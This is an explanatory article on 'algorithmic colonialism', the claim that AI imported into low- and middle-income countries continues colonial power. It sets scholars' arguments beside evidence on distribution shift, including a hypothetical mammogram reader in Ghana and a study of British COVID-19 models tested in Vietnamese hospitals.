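# Algorithmic colonialism: power and imported machine learning in low- and middle-income countries

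## What algorithmic colonialism means

Algorithmic colonialism is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) built by powerful foreign firms and institutions reproduces colonial relations of control and dependence in the countries that import it. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane set out the idea in 2019 and 2020, mostly with African examples, and researchers in health and machine learning have since taken it up. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program, called a model, learns from examples how to make predictions. People make many decisions before such a model reaches a patient, and the dispute over the term is largely about who makes them.

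### From choosing the problem to maintenance

Suppose a company in the United States builds a model to check mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer, and a public hospital in Ghana installs it. This hypothetical case draws on conditions that researchers have described.

The company first decides what the model will predict, for whom, and what will count as success, a step researchers call problem formulation. Here it decides that the model will look for cancer in mammograms and that success means finding more of it. Nobody in Ghana takes part, and a Ghanaian health ministry starting from its own patients might have picked a different problem. *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2020) cites a comparison by Eleanor Black and Robyn Richmond of early detection in sub-Saharan Africa and in rich countries. They found that mammography is not an effective way to reduce breast cancer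 deaths in the region, because patients are younger, arrive with more advanced disease and have fewer treatments available. Self-examination and examination by a clinician seem to serve women there better. If that is right, even a perfectly accurate mammogram reader could be the wrong thing to buy.

Money bears on this first choice too. Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2023), in *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning*, write that many African governments have little to spend on machine learning research for health, so researchers end up defining problems to suit outside funders more than local needs. (A badly chosen target can do harm inside a rich country as well. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, recount how a widely used American algorithm chose patients for extra care by looking at their health spending, and so turned away African-American patients at a higher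 rate than white patients.)

Next the company collects data from places where images are plentiful, digital and linked to a later diagnosis, which in practice means American hospitals. According to Asiedu and colleagues, most of the large open health datasets come from outside Africa, and the open African ones are mostly surveys, since few facilities keep electronic records. Scanners are expensive to buy and maintain, and hospitals that own one may not store its images digitally. So Ghanaian women can be missing from the data even though no one decided to leave them out, because the company and its partner hospitals simply used the archives they had.

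In training, engineers adjust the model until its outputs match the recorded diagnoses. They also choose the threshold for flagging an image, which balances missed cancers against false alarms. They are likely to choose it with American clinics in mind, where a woman with a suspicious image can usually get a biopsy nearby. Asiedu and colleagues describe African hospitals that send patients to outside laboratories, which can mean a journey to a city for rural patients. A false alarm is a much greater burden for these patients, but they have no say in where the engineers set the threshold.

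The company then tests the model on images it held back from training. A high score is good evidence that the model works for American women scanned on American machines, but weaker evidence that it works for anyone else. Engineers call this problem distribution shift. Asiedu and colleagues point out that imaging models from rich countries generalise poorly because scanner quality varies, and that triple-negative breast cancer, a form that does not respond to several of the standard drugs, is more common among people of African ancestry. Testing the model on the Ghanaian hospital's own images before doctors rely on it, which is called local validation, would show how much these differences matter. The company has little reason to pay for this test unless a regulator, a funder or the hospital insists.

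People in Ghana make decisions about the tool only when it is installed. The hospital's managers or the ministry can accept or refuse it, choose which clinics get it, and decide whether a radiologist may override its results, but they cannot easily ask for a different tool. Imaging equipment tends to be in cities and to cost patients more, so the benefits will probably reach better-off urban women first.

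The foreign company again makes the decisions about maintenance. Because it holds the code, it chooses when to retrain the model, on whose images and at what price, and when to stop supporting it. The hospital could retrain the model itself if it had the permission, staff and enough stored images, but many hospitals lack all of these. Local people therefore control only the fifth of the six steps. Arrangements vary, however. If a ministry commissioned the tool or Ghanaian radiologists labelled the training images, local people would control more than one step.

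### Rich countries, poor countries and the Global South

Most of the evidence on such tools sorts countries by income. The World Bank divides countries into four groups by gross national income per person, which is roughly what a country's residents earn at home and abroad divided by their number. Countries in the top group are called high-income countries (HICs), and those in the other three are called low- and middle-income countries (LMICs). Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) gives the thresholds for July 1, 2026 through June 30, 2027.

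| Group | Income per person in 2025 | Some members |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $1,175 or less | Malawi, Rwanda, Uganda |
| Lower-middle | $1,176 to $4,635 | Ghana, India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle | $4,636 to $14,375 | Brazil, China, South Africa, Viet Nam |
| High | More than $14,375 | Chile, Saudi Arabia, United Kingdom, United States |

The World Bank revises its income groups every July, and a country can change group for reasons that have little to do with its hospitals or software industry. In the Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026), Viet Nam's rise to the upper-middle-income group follows years of export-led growth. Togo left the low-income group mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which raised its calculated income per person.

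"Global South" is a looser and more political term. Writers use it for most of Africa, Latin America, Asia and the Pacific, often with a shared history of colonial rule in mind, and it has no official threshold for membership. "Majority world" covers much the same countries and emphasizes that most people live there. Neither term matches the World Bank's income groups. Chile and Uruguay are high-income, though many writers place them in the Global South, while Ukraine and Serbia are middle-income, though hardly anyone places them there. The World Bank also classifies territories that are not independent. New Caledonia, which France governs, and Guam, which the United States governs, both count as high-income, so income is a poor guide to whether a place is still under outside rule.

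China is also hard to classify because it is both an LMIC by income and a major exporter of AI. Birhane's example of facial recognition coming to Harare, the capital of Zimbabwe, draws on a news report about technology from China. Mohamed and colleagues warn that pairs such as "North and South" oversimplify people's experience if writers use them carelessly. Income groups have fixed boundaries, so they are better for counting grants, authors or datasets, but they leave out the history on which much of the argument about colonialism depends.

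### Colonialism and coloniality

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* describes colonialism as a practice of domination in which one people subjugates another, and uses the word for the European project of settlement, violent dispossession and political rule that began in the sixteenth century. It uses "imperialism" for domination with little permanent settlement, but notes that scholars do not draw this distinction consistently. The foreign power held sovereignty whether it ruled directly through its own officials or indirectly through local assemblies and rulers who paid tribute.

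Maldonado-Torres, in *On the Coloniality of Being* (2007), distinguishes coloniality from colonialism. Under colonialism, a nation's sovereignty rests on the power of another nation. Coloniality refers to long-standing patterns of power that grew out of colonialism and still shape culture, work, personal relations and the production of knowledge after the colonial administration has gone. The idea comes from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who argues in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* that formal, political colonial domination has been defeated, but that Western Europeans and their descendants in North America remain the main beneficiaries of a worldwide concentration of resources.

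Language is one example. Britain stopped governing Ghana in 1957, but English is still the country's official language. Asiedu and colleagues note that colonial languages remain the languages of education and professional life across Africa, and that people who speak lesser-known dialects face barriers when they seek care. No foreign official enforces this today, but software that handles English well and Ghanaian languages badly would add to the pattern, whatever its makers intended.

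Scholars disagree, or at least differ in emphasis, about how broadly to apply the term "coloniality". Mohamed and colleagues define it as what survives colonialism, and apply it wherever present-day activities show colonial traits such as the appropriation of territory, the exploitation of labour or the direct control of social structures. Maldonado-Torres, who uses the term more strictly, denies that coloniality is simply the residue of any colonial relation. He ties it to the conquest of the Americas, which combined a racial ranking of people with a new system for controlling labour. Under the broader definition, almost any lasting imbalance between a former empire and a former colony qualifies. A critic of the mammogram reader who used the stricter definition would have to connect the tool to that particular order of race and labour, which is much harder.

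### Data colonialism, digital colonialism and algorithmic colonialism

Three compound terms circulate in this literature, and writers often blur them. They differ in what the foreign party controls.

Data colonialism means taking data about people as a free raw material, for the benefit of those who collect it. Mohamed and colleagues credit the idea to several theorists, including Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who argue that turning human relations into data, and the data into a commodity, recreates a colonising form of power. Birhane gives the example of a lending app that gathers a borrower's browsing history, location and spending on phone credit to score her for a loan.

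Digital colonialism usually means foreign control of the platforms, networks, software and servers that everything else runs on. Citing a 2019 article on the subject by Michael Kwet, Birhane names Facebook, Google, Uber and Netflix among the firms that control much of Africa's digital ecosystem. Birhane's paper uses "digital colonialism" and "algorithmic colonialism" almost interchangeably, so the distinction here is clearer than it is in actual usage.

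Algorithmic colonialism concerns models and the decisions people hand over to them. If the Ghanaian case is an example, it is because the hospital uses a model with American goals and an American threshold to decide which women come back for a biopsy, and comes to depend on it. The three forms of colonialism can occur separately. The complaint about the model would still apply if the company never took an image from Ghana, which would rule out data colonialism, and the hospital ran the model on its own computers. Conversely, a firm could take the hospital's whole image archive without ever selling the hospital a tool.

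### How the term spread

The argument grew out of CyFyAfrica, a large technology conference in Tangier, Morocco, which Birhane attended in June 2019 as a doctoral student at University College Dublin. Birhane later told the ETC Group, an organisation that monitors new technologies, that speaker after speaker promised machine learning would lift Africans out of poverty and that hardly anyone pushed back. Birhane wrote a frustrated blog post, then turned it into an essay, *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2019), which the magazine Real Life published on July 18. By Birhane's account, a journal run by one of the conference's hosts had rejected a version of it as too critical. The colonial comparison is still slight in the essay, appearing outside the title only where Birhane objects to talk of "mining" people for data.

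Birhane's talk *Algorithmic Colonization* (2019), at a workshop on machine learning for the developing world, likened the spread of Western-made AI through Africa to past colonial conquests. The journal paper of August 2020 set out the comparison in full, including its limits. According to the paper, governments led the older colonialism and used force, whereas corporations lead the new one and work through infrastructure and software. Birhane also wrote that the target of the criticism is a business model, and that Western AI is not objectionable merely for being Western.

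In a paper accepted that May, Mohamed, Png and Isaac, two of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, used the term "algorithmic coloniality" for the ways algorithms affect who gets resources, how people behave and how existing discrimination continues. They presented the term as building on data colonialism. "Coloniality" avoids the objection to "colonialism" that no company governs Ghana, because coloniality can exist without formal rule.

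By 2023 the term had reached health research, where Asiedu and colleagues gave it the form most useful for testing. They wrote that most machine learning models rely on high-income countries for problem formulation, personnel, resources and data, and that low- and middle-income countries may import the results with little regulation, which creates a risk of algorithmic colonialism. These four inputs map fairly well onto the steps above. Problem formulation and data are the first two steps, personnel are the engineers who train and test, and resources are the money and computing power that every step uses. Asiedu and colleagues describe a risk, not an established fact, and they give no count to support "most", so each input needs its own evidence. Four of the six researchers worked wholly or partly for Google, one of the companies Birhane criticises by name, so people inside the industry use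 the term too.

### Four positions

People who agree on the facts of the Ghanaian case can still disagree about what is wrong with it. Some see it as a continuation of colonialism and hold that one-sided control over problems, data and money is itself the harm, even if the tool works well. Others think the trouble is that the model was neither trained nor tested on patients like these, and that better samples and local trials could fix this no matter who owns the model. A third group puts access first and argues that where there is no radiologist, an imperfect foreign tool may save people who would die waiting for a local one. A fourth group may accept much of the criticism but reserves the word "colonialism" for conquest and rule, and thinks a company selling software to a sovereign state should be described differently.

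## The case that imported AI continues colonial power

Of these four positions, the first makes the largest claim, because it does not depend on the tool working badly. Birhane makes the case at length for Africa, and it comes down to four premises:

1. Companies now hold much of the control that colonial governments once held, because they own the networks, platforms and software on which a society depends.
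2. Tools carry the values of the people who make them, including their ideas of what counts as a problem and what would solve it.
3. The companies treat what people do and say as raw material, free for the taking.
4. Imported tools hold back local products and leave the importing country dependent on foreign software.

Critics conclude that AI imported on these terms continues the colonial relationship of control and dependence, with companies in the role once held by governors.

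### Facebook's map and Johannesburg's cameras

Birhane draws on Shoshana Zuboff's book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) to explain how a company could take control without soldiers. The book describes conquest as a series of declarations. The invaders first invent a legal justification, then declare the territory theirs, and then build institutions that turn the declaration into a fact.

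Birhane thinks Facebook did something similar in 2016, when it announced that it was making a population density map of most of Africa. The company combined satellite images and population data with computer vision (software that identifies objects in images). It justified the project as a way to create knowledge about where Africans live, connect people who had no internet and provide humanitarian aid. Birhane questions Facebook's authority more than the map's accuracy. She argues that by drawing the map, the company appointed itself the judge of what counts as knowledge about the continent's population.

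This case suits the first position well because Birhane objects to the map without naming anyone it harmed. It is also rather thinly documented, since she does not report whether any African government objected, whether national statistics offices could correct the map, or who used it. Facebook's authority looks weak if a health ministry can use the map to plan a vaccination campaign, but much stronger if aid agencies trust the company's figures over the ministry's own census.

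Birhane argues that a model has built-in answers to questions of value on which societies differ, such as which problems are urgent and which personal facts are sensitive. Her medical example is breast screening. She also mentions software that nudges people towards certain eating or exercise habits, which lets its makers decide what good health looks like.

Her most detailed case is Vumacam, a company that runs a network of security cameras in Johannesburg, stores the video centrally and uses AI to flag unusual behaviour. The company calls its technology neutral. Birhane, relying on a 2019 article by Michael Kwet, writes that the people it flags tend to be black, and most commonly manual workers such as builders. Kwet compares the cameras with the passbooks that the apartheid government used to segregate the population. The software could single out these workers without any racist instruction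 in its code. If it treats whatever is rare on a street as suspicious, a labourer on foot in a rich suburb will stand out. But Birhane gives no count of alerts, so it is hard to know how strong the tendency is.

Vumacam is also an awkward example of imported AI, because it is a South African company and Birhane does not trace its software to a foreign maker. The case fits the idea of coloniality better, since a local firm's cameras may be reproducing a racial order that outlived the colonial and apartheid governments that set it up.

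The premise about raw material is partly about attitude. Birhane objects to talk of a "data rich continent" because it leaves out the person behind each data point and whether that person consented. Lending apps are her main example of the practice. Evidence on income and market share, rather than a close reading of how companies talk, can show whether such firms take more than they give and whether imports hold back local products.

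### Oppression, exploitation and dispossession

Mohamed and colleagues put the colonial comparison to a different use. They write for AI researchers, and they hope that a knowledge of history will help these researchers notice harms before they happen. They sort the harms into three forms:

- **Algorithmic oppression** is the unjust subordination of one social group to another through automated systems.
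- **Algorithmic exploitation** is unfair advantage that institutions and industries take of people, often people who are already marginalised, for their own benefit.
- **Algorithmic dispossession** is the concentration of power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority, with the help of regulation, at the expense of the majority.

Within these forms they pick out five "sites of coloniality", areas of AI practice whose inequalities they connect to colonial history.

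| Form | Site | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oppression | Algorithmic decision systems | Kenya's biometric identity scheme |
| Exploitation | Ghost work (the hidden labour of labelling data) | Prisoners who label training data |
| Exploitation | Beta-testing | Cambridge Analytica in Nigeria and Kenya |
| Dispossession | National policies and AI governance | The 2019 "Osaka Track" declaration on data flows |
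| Dispossession | International social development | Aid programmes that put the people they help under surveillance |

Birhane explains how the Kenyan scheme could oppress people. To enrol, Kenyans needed papers such as an identity card and a birth certificate, which some ethnic and religious minorities have long had trouble obtaining. Anyone who failed to enrol could then struggle to register a business, find a job or travel. Kenya's High Court delayed the scheme in January 2020. The harm would come from the Kenyan government's rule about paperwork, so even a perfectly accurate fingerprint reader would not prevent it.

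India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track at the 2019 G20 summit because, according to Mohamed and colleagues, it did not represent their interests and priorities. Mohamed and colleagues see the same imbalance in AI ethics, where a 2019 review of published guidelines found Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia under-represented. Both are fair evidence that richer countries write the rules. But the three governments were able to reject the rules at Osaka, so they had more freedom than a colony did.

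Mohamed and colleagues borrow two terms to describe such relations: "metropole", a centre of power, and "periphery", the places subject to its decisions. Historically the metropole was London or Paris. They suggest that technology corporations now occupy a similar position, with consumers and civil society on the periphery. On this view, a Facebook user in Paris is also on the periphery, so the terms no longer follow national borders. *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development* later used the same three forms to describe the continent's position.

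### Ethics dumping and Cambridge Analytica

Beta-testing, which means trying out early versions of software on real users, has an unusually specific colonial parallel, as British colonies served as a laboratory for new medical and scientific practices. Mohamed and colleagues see a successor in ethics dumping, in which an organisation moves its testing to a country because the country lacks safeguards, or because the test would be illegal at home. They pair it with "ethics shirking", the failure to protect people from harm beyond what the law demands. The two can compound each other, since a company that tests where the law demands little can do little to protect people and still comply with the law.

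Such cases also occur in rich countries. Palantir, an American data analytics firm, experimented with predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval, and Mohamed and colleagues report that this disproportionately affected African-Americans.

Their main example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that used personal data to target voters. They write that it tested and developed its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, intending to use them later in American and British elections. They say it chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weak. They add, citing Nyabola (2018), that using the tools interfered with the elections and damaged social cohesion.

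The sequence is only partly correct. Nigeria voted in March 2015, before the two contests people usually associate with the firm, Britain's June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and the American presidential election that November. Kenya did not vote until August 2017, so the Kenyan campaign cannot have been a rehearsal for either, though the firm might have had later elections in mind.

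The claim about motive is harder to establish than the claim about dates. A consultancy works where clients will pay it, so a firm that finds weak laws in a client's country has not necessarily chosen the country for those laws. Internal documents or staff testimony could settle this. The firm's own boasts are poor evidence that it changed an election, because a firm that sells influence has a strong incentive to exaggerate its effect on voters. Mohamed and colleagues also ask why the firm's conduct drew international attention only once it had begun to affect Western democracies. Their question still matters if the firm's motive and its effect on voters are uncertain, because it concerns whose elections the world thinks worth protecting.

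### From the mine to the data

Birhane's argument mostly begins when a foreign tool or platform arrives. Other decolonial scholars begin much earlier, with the mines that supply the metals in a computer. They use Quijano's idea of a "colonial matrix of power", meaning control over four connected areas of life: the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Race links these areas. Colonial rulers reserved wages and high office for white people and confined others to slavery and serfdom, and Quijano argues that work and resources are still distributed along similar lines.

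In AI, scholars have applied the matrix mainly to the economy and to knowledge. About 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal that electronics makers need, comes from Africa. Workers in countries such as India, Kenya and the Philippines label data for low pay, while secure, well-paid engineering jobs cluster in a few Western cities. For knowledge, a good example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers worldwide have used to train and compare image models. About 45% of its pictures came from the United States. China and India, where more than a third of the world's people live, together supplied only a few per cent. A model trained on such a collection may treat American streets and kitchens as the norm, and its makers may then describe it as general-purpose.

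Using the matrix, a critic can describe installing the mammogram reader in Ghana as the last step in a chain to which Africans have already contributed metal and perhaps labour. The complaint no longer depends on how well the model reads mammograms. The matrix also provides the connection to race and labour that Maldonado-Torres's stricter sense of coloniality requires.

The argument's weakness is its breadth. An X-ray machine without AI has a similar supply chain, so the argument may be about the world economy, with AI as the latest product. Countries can also change their place in the chain. Mexico has stopped private companies from mining its lithium, and China, which European powers once exploited, now aims to lead the world in AI.

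The matrix includes minerals and labour, whereas data colonialism concentrates on data alone. Couldry and Mejias (2024), in *Today's colonial "data grab" is deepening global inequalities*, compare the capture of daily life as data with the land grabs of earlier empires. They insist that it is a new stage of colonialism and not just an improvement in capitalist technique, because a capitalist, at least in principle, buys labour or materials, whereas a coloniser declares a resource free to take before it reaches any market. Their paper *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* sets this thesis beside a decade of related work, including studies of racism and data. Couldry has more recently turned to AI itself, describing in a keynote in Bremen how business and government exploit everyday life once it has become data, according to notes by Bruns (2025) in *Fighting the Colonial Extractivism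 of Artificial Intelligence*.

This theory differs from Birhane's in its geography, because companies collect data on people everywhere and the main beneficiaries are technology elites in the United States and China. The division between North and South therefore matters less than it did under the old empires. *Data colonialism comes home to the US* (Couldry and Mejias, 2025) even applies the idea to developments in the American government.

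This makes data colonialism difficult to use as an argument against imported AI in particular. If an office worker in Ohio also lives under data colonialism, the concept cannot by itself explain what is wrong with selling a mammogram reader to Ghana. A critic would have to add that Ghanaians have weaker legal protection or get less in return for their data. Both may well be true, and researchers can measure both.

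### Recent versions of the argument

The argument now has a sizeable academic literature. In *Towards Ethical and Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis at Lancaster University, Abraham (2025) reviews 50 studies of AI ethics in postcolonial settings and reports three connected patterns: structural dependency, algorithmic colonialism and "epistemic erasure", or the pushing aside of local knowledge.

Abraham chose the 50 studies partly for their theoretical approach, so they should not be counted as 50 independent findings that imported AI is colonial. The searches used phrases such as "algorithmic colonialism", "data colonialism" and "technological dependency", and returned 3,647 records. After removing duplicates, Abraham screened 2,432 records by title and abstract and read about 220 in full. To be included, a study had to engage with postcolonial, decolonial or critical social theory, or something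 close to it. Abraham also excluded purely technical studies and anything not in English. A paper showing that a foreign model worked very well in a Ghanaian hospital would have qualified only if it also discussed theory of this kind. The review is a good guide to what scholars in this tradition think, which was its purpose, and Abraham openly describes the postcolonial stance as a deliberate choice. However, it cannot be used to estimate how common the pattern is among imported tools. The same caution applies to *Colonial structures in AI* (2026), which also reviews a single tradition, Latin American decolonial literature.

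Abraham also draws on 45 interviews and one focus group, in which AI developers in Nigeria and Ghana described foreign control, data leaving their countries, limited representation and "technological mimicry", the copying of Western systems as a sign of being modern. Abraham, Sutanto and colleagues (2026) also studied developers in the region. In *AI Ethical Challenges*, they connect West Africa's exposure to harm with a lack of available data and research. Developers' accounts deserve weight because they know this work firsthand. But they also compete with the foreign firms, and a patient or a borrower might see the same imported tool differently.

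In *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa*, Effoduh (2026) extends the argument from AI tools to the rules that govern them. Effoduh argues that the African Union's Continental AI Strategy and national initiatives bring foreign models of governance into African settings with little adaptation to local legal traditions and ways of knowing. If so, an African government could write its own AI rules and still reproduce a hierarchy that began under colonial rule. This claim is stronger than Mohamed and colleagues' complaint that poorer countries had too little say in the text of the Osaka Track.

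### How the conclusion depends on the premises

Birhane objects to a business model and expressly does not reject AI. She thinks that good data and secure ways of sharing it could improve health care and education, and that data on gender inequality in Ethiopia would help the country plan. She praises a model that a Kenyan researcher named Wayua and her team built to diagnose early disease in cassava plants. The conclusion therefore applies only to AI imported on the terms described in the premises. The argument would hardly apply to a ministry that chose a foreign tool for a problem of its own, kept control of the data and could change supplier.

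Birhane does not present Africans simply as victims. She criticises technologists on the continent who adopt AI indiscriminately, and she describes ministers and officials at the Tangier conference applauding the newest tools. This complicates the comparison with colonialism, because colonial powers were not usually invited.

Two of the premises are mainly empirical. Researchers can find out who owns the networks and look for local products that failed after a foreign rival arrived, though it would be hard to prove that the rival caused the failures. The premises about values and raw material mix fact with interpretation. Researchers can check whether a hospital's model uses a threshold that engineers chose for American clinics, but calling that threshold a Western value is an interpretation. They can also learn from contracts and consent forms what a company took and on what terms, but "free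 for the taking" is a judgement about the company's attitude.

Even if all four are true, calling the control "colonial" requires a further argument, and scholars in this tradition do not all make the same one. Birhane often claims *resemblance*, writing that the new control shares characteristics with colonialism or echoes it. Mohamed and colleagues claim *descent*, arguing that present inequalities grew out of colonial ones. Couldry and Mejias claim *identity*, arguing that the data grab is a new stage of colonialism itself. Resemblance is the easiest to defend but the least informative, because many unequal relationships resemble colonialism in some respect. Descent requires historical evidence, while identity requires a definition of colonialism that does not depend on conquest and foreign rule. Objections to the term focus on the identity claim. *Digital Bandung*, in The Ideas Letter,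 for instance, criticizes scholars of data colonialism for using "empire" too loosely.

If the mammogram reader worked very well in Ghana, finding cancers early in women whom doctors could then treat, Birhane's claim that Western AI is unfit for African problems would be wrong about this tool. Most of Birhane's other claims would still hold. The company would still own the model and decide when to change it, and it might still take images without paying for them. The concern about local products would grow, since a Ghanaian start-up would find it harder to compete with an excellent foreign tool than with a bad one.

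Whether anything would still be wrong depends on whether power is objectionable when it does no visible harm. Abraham takes domination to be the ability to influence or restrict other people's choices at will. By this definition, a company dominates a hospital if it could withdraw the model or double the price tomorrow, even if it never does. Abraham makes a similar point about African developers who rent computing power from Amazon or Google and have few options if the terms change.

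A sceptic can reply that the ministry signed a contract and is free to cancel it, which no colony could do. This is a good reply if the freedom is real. But if the hospital has let its radiologists go and no local supplier has survived, cancelling would leave it with no way to read mammograms, and the ministry's freedom is mainly formal. The argument that imported AI continues colonial power can therefore hold even when the tool works well, but it is unlikely to hold when the buyer can easily replace the tool.

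### Claims that evidence could support or refute

The claim that imported AI continues colonial power is too broad to test as a whole. It combines at least six smaller claims, and someone could accept some and reject others.

- **Outsiders choose the problems.** Counts of funders, authors and research topics would bear on this. The claim would be in trouble if local institutions set the goals of most tools in use.
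- **Imported tools serve local people worse.** Trials in the place of use can check this tool by tool, provided that local people have a say in what counts as success.
- **Companies take data and give little back.** Contracts, consent records and figures on who earns the income would show how far this is true.
- **Imports hold back local products.** The useful comparison is between similar markets with and without a dominant foreign supplier. The claim would weaken if local firms grew faster where foreign tools were common, perhaps by building on them.
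- **Companies choose test sites for their weak protections.** Evidence that a test took place in a country with weak laws is not enough. It would take documents or testimony about why the company went there, or a pattern of tests moving away when laws get stricter.
- **The dependence comes from colonial history.** Mohamed and colleagues point out that many data labellers live in former colonies. But most low- and middle-income countries are former colonies, so their location alone proves little. A better test would compare countries with similar incomes and different histories. European powers never colonised Thailand, and Italy occupied Ethiopia for only about five years. If such countries depend on foreign AI as heavily as former colonies of similar income and size, then poverty and small markets may explain the pattern without any help from colonialism. A defender could answer that coloniality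 shapes the whole world economy, including the countries that escaped colonial rule. That may be so, but it becomes difficult to say what evidence would then count against the claim.

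## The case that the fault lies in data and testing

People who blame data and testing make claims that are easier to check than claims about colonial history. They think an imported model goes wrong in Ghana for much the same reason that a model from the north of India may go wrong in the south, which is that its makers trained it on one group of people and a hospital is using it on another. Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko (2021) give the Indian example in *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. They advise tuning a model to a new population before using it there, and warn that skipping this step can lead to more wrong classifications.

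If this view is right, models should also lose accuracy when they move between two hospitals in the same rich country, or between two poor countries. Local data should restore most of the lost accuracy. Among comparable patients, it should make no difference whether a model is foreign.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

A model takes inputs *x*, such as a patient's blood results, and predicts an outcome *y*, such as whether she has COVID-19. Training estimates P(*y* | *x*), the probability of the outcome among patients with the same inputs. Three things can differ between the place where the model is trained and the place where it is used.

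The distribution of a model's inputs, which statisticians write as P(*x*), can change. Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, compared patients at four British hospital groups with patients at the Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Ho Chi Minh City. Breathing rate and temperature differed most. The researchers suggest this is because staff on busy wards may not have counted breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell, and because they took temperatures in the armpit with non-digital thermometers.

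The outcome can become more or less common, which is a shift in P(*y*). Between 4% and 12% of the British patients had COVID-19, compared with 75% of those in Ho Chi Minh City.

The relation between inputs and outcomes, P(*y* | *x*), can also change, so that the same inputs point to a different outcome. Fletcher and colleagues describe a 1990s case in which researchers trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die within 30 days. The model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. According to Fletcher and colleagues, these patients had more experience with lung trouble and sought care sooner, which kept their death rate down. In a district where the nearest hospital is a day's journey away, the same medical record might indicate high risk.

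Bayes' theorem connects the three quantities:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*x* | *y*) × P(*y*) / P(*x*)

Suppose a disease becomes more common, but sick patients look the same as before and so do healthy ones. Then P(*x* | *y*) stays fixed, and each patient's probability of disease rises by a calculable amount. For example, suppose a model trained where 5% of patients have the disease gives a patient a 20% probability of having it, or odds of 1 to 4. In a hospital where 70% have the disease, the overall odds are 7 to 3 instead of 1 to 19, about 44 times higher. The patient's odds rise by the same factor, to about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%.

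Hospitals can make this correction without retraining the model if they know roughly how common the disease is locally. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examines 30 medical image tasks and finds that ignoring a change in prevalence distorts a model's probabilities, its decisions and the estimates of its performance. Its proposed remedy starts with an estimate of local prevalence. If the relation itself has changed, this correction doesn't work, and someone has to collect local patients' outcomes.

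### What a result means at 5% and at 70%

People often confuse the different measures of a model's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A doctor does not yet know who is sick, so she needs the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not.

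Imagine a model with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, and two hospitals that each use it on 10,000 patients.

| | Hospital where 5% have the disease | Hospital where 70% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 425 of 500 | 5,950 of 7,000 |
| Sick patients missed | 75 | 1,050 |
| Healthy patients cleared | 7,600 of 9,500 | 2,400 of 3,000 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 1,900 | 600 |
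| Negative results that are right | 7,600 of 7,675 (99%) | 2,400 of 3,450 (70%) |
| Positive results that are right | 425 of 2,325 (18%) | 5,950 of 6,550 (91%) |

The model is the same in both columns. At the first hospital, almost none of the patients sent home after a negative result have the disease. At the second, three in ten do. A company that sold the tool as "99% reliable for ruling out disease" would be right about the first hospital, but the claim would be dangerous at the second even if the model had been trained well.

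To measure a model's performance in a way that does not depend on how common the disease is, researchers often use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC measures only ranking, a model can have a high AUROC even when its threshold for flagging patients is badly wrong for the hospital. If only the threshold is wrong, moving it takes much less work than retraining the model.

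### British COVID-19 models in Vietnam

*Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals* (Yang, Dung and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of a rich country's models in a poorer one. Researchers from Oxford and two Vietnamese hospitals trained models on Oxford patients to recognise COVID-19 from vital signs and blood tests taken at admission. They then tested the models on 72,223 patients at four British hospital groups and 3,431 patients in Vietnam, at a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City and the National Hospital for Tropical Diseases in Hanoi.

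The AUROC was about 0.8 in Britain. The best model, a neural network, scored 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi, where it was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Since AUROC does not depend on how common a disease is, the high share of COVID-19 patients cannot explain this fall.

The threshold, which the researchers had set to catch 85% of COVID-19 cases, also failed in Hanoi. It caught 83% of cases there, but it also flagged 84% of the patients who did not have COVID-19. On these figures, a negative result would have been right about 33% of the time. Since 35% of the patients did not have COVID-19, a negative result would not have helped a doctor rule it out. In Britain, negative results were right more than 94% of the time.

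Yang and colleagues tried two ways to fix the problem. They used transfer learning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of local data, and they also trained a new model from scratch on data from Vietnamese patients alone.

| Neural network | AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City | AUROC in Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| British model, unchanged | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| New model trained in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.664 | 0.639 |
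| British model with further training in Ho Chi Minh City | 0.707 | 0.653 |
| New model trained in Hanoi | 0.608 | 0.662 |
| British model with further training in Hanoi | 0.656 | 0.650 |

Every model trained on data from Vietnamese patients beat the one trained without such data. Transfer learning did better than training from scratch in three of the four comparisons, by at most 0.05, and slightly worse in the fourth. British data therefore seem to have been of some use in Vietnam, but most of the improvement came from local data.

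The study changed the country's income and the mix of patients at the same time, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to moving from a rich country to a poorer one. The British patients came from emergency departments, where someone without COVID-19 might have a broken leg. The Vietnamese patients were in intensive care at infectious disease hospitals, which took referrals of severe COVID-19 cases during the pandemic. Patients there who did not have COVID-19 typically had another infection, such as bacterial pneumonia, which is much harder to distinguish from COVID-19 using blood tests and vital signs. The Oxford models might also have performed poorly in an infectious disease unit in Birmingham.

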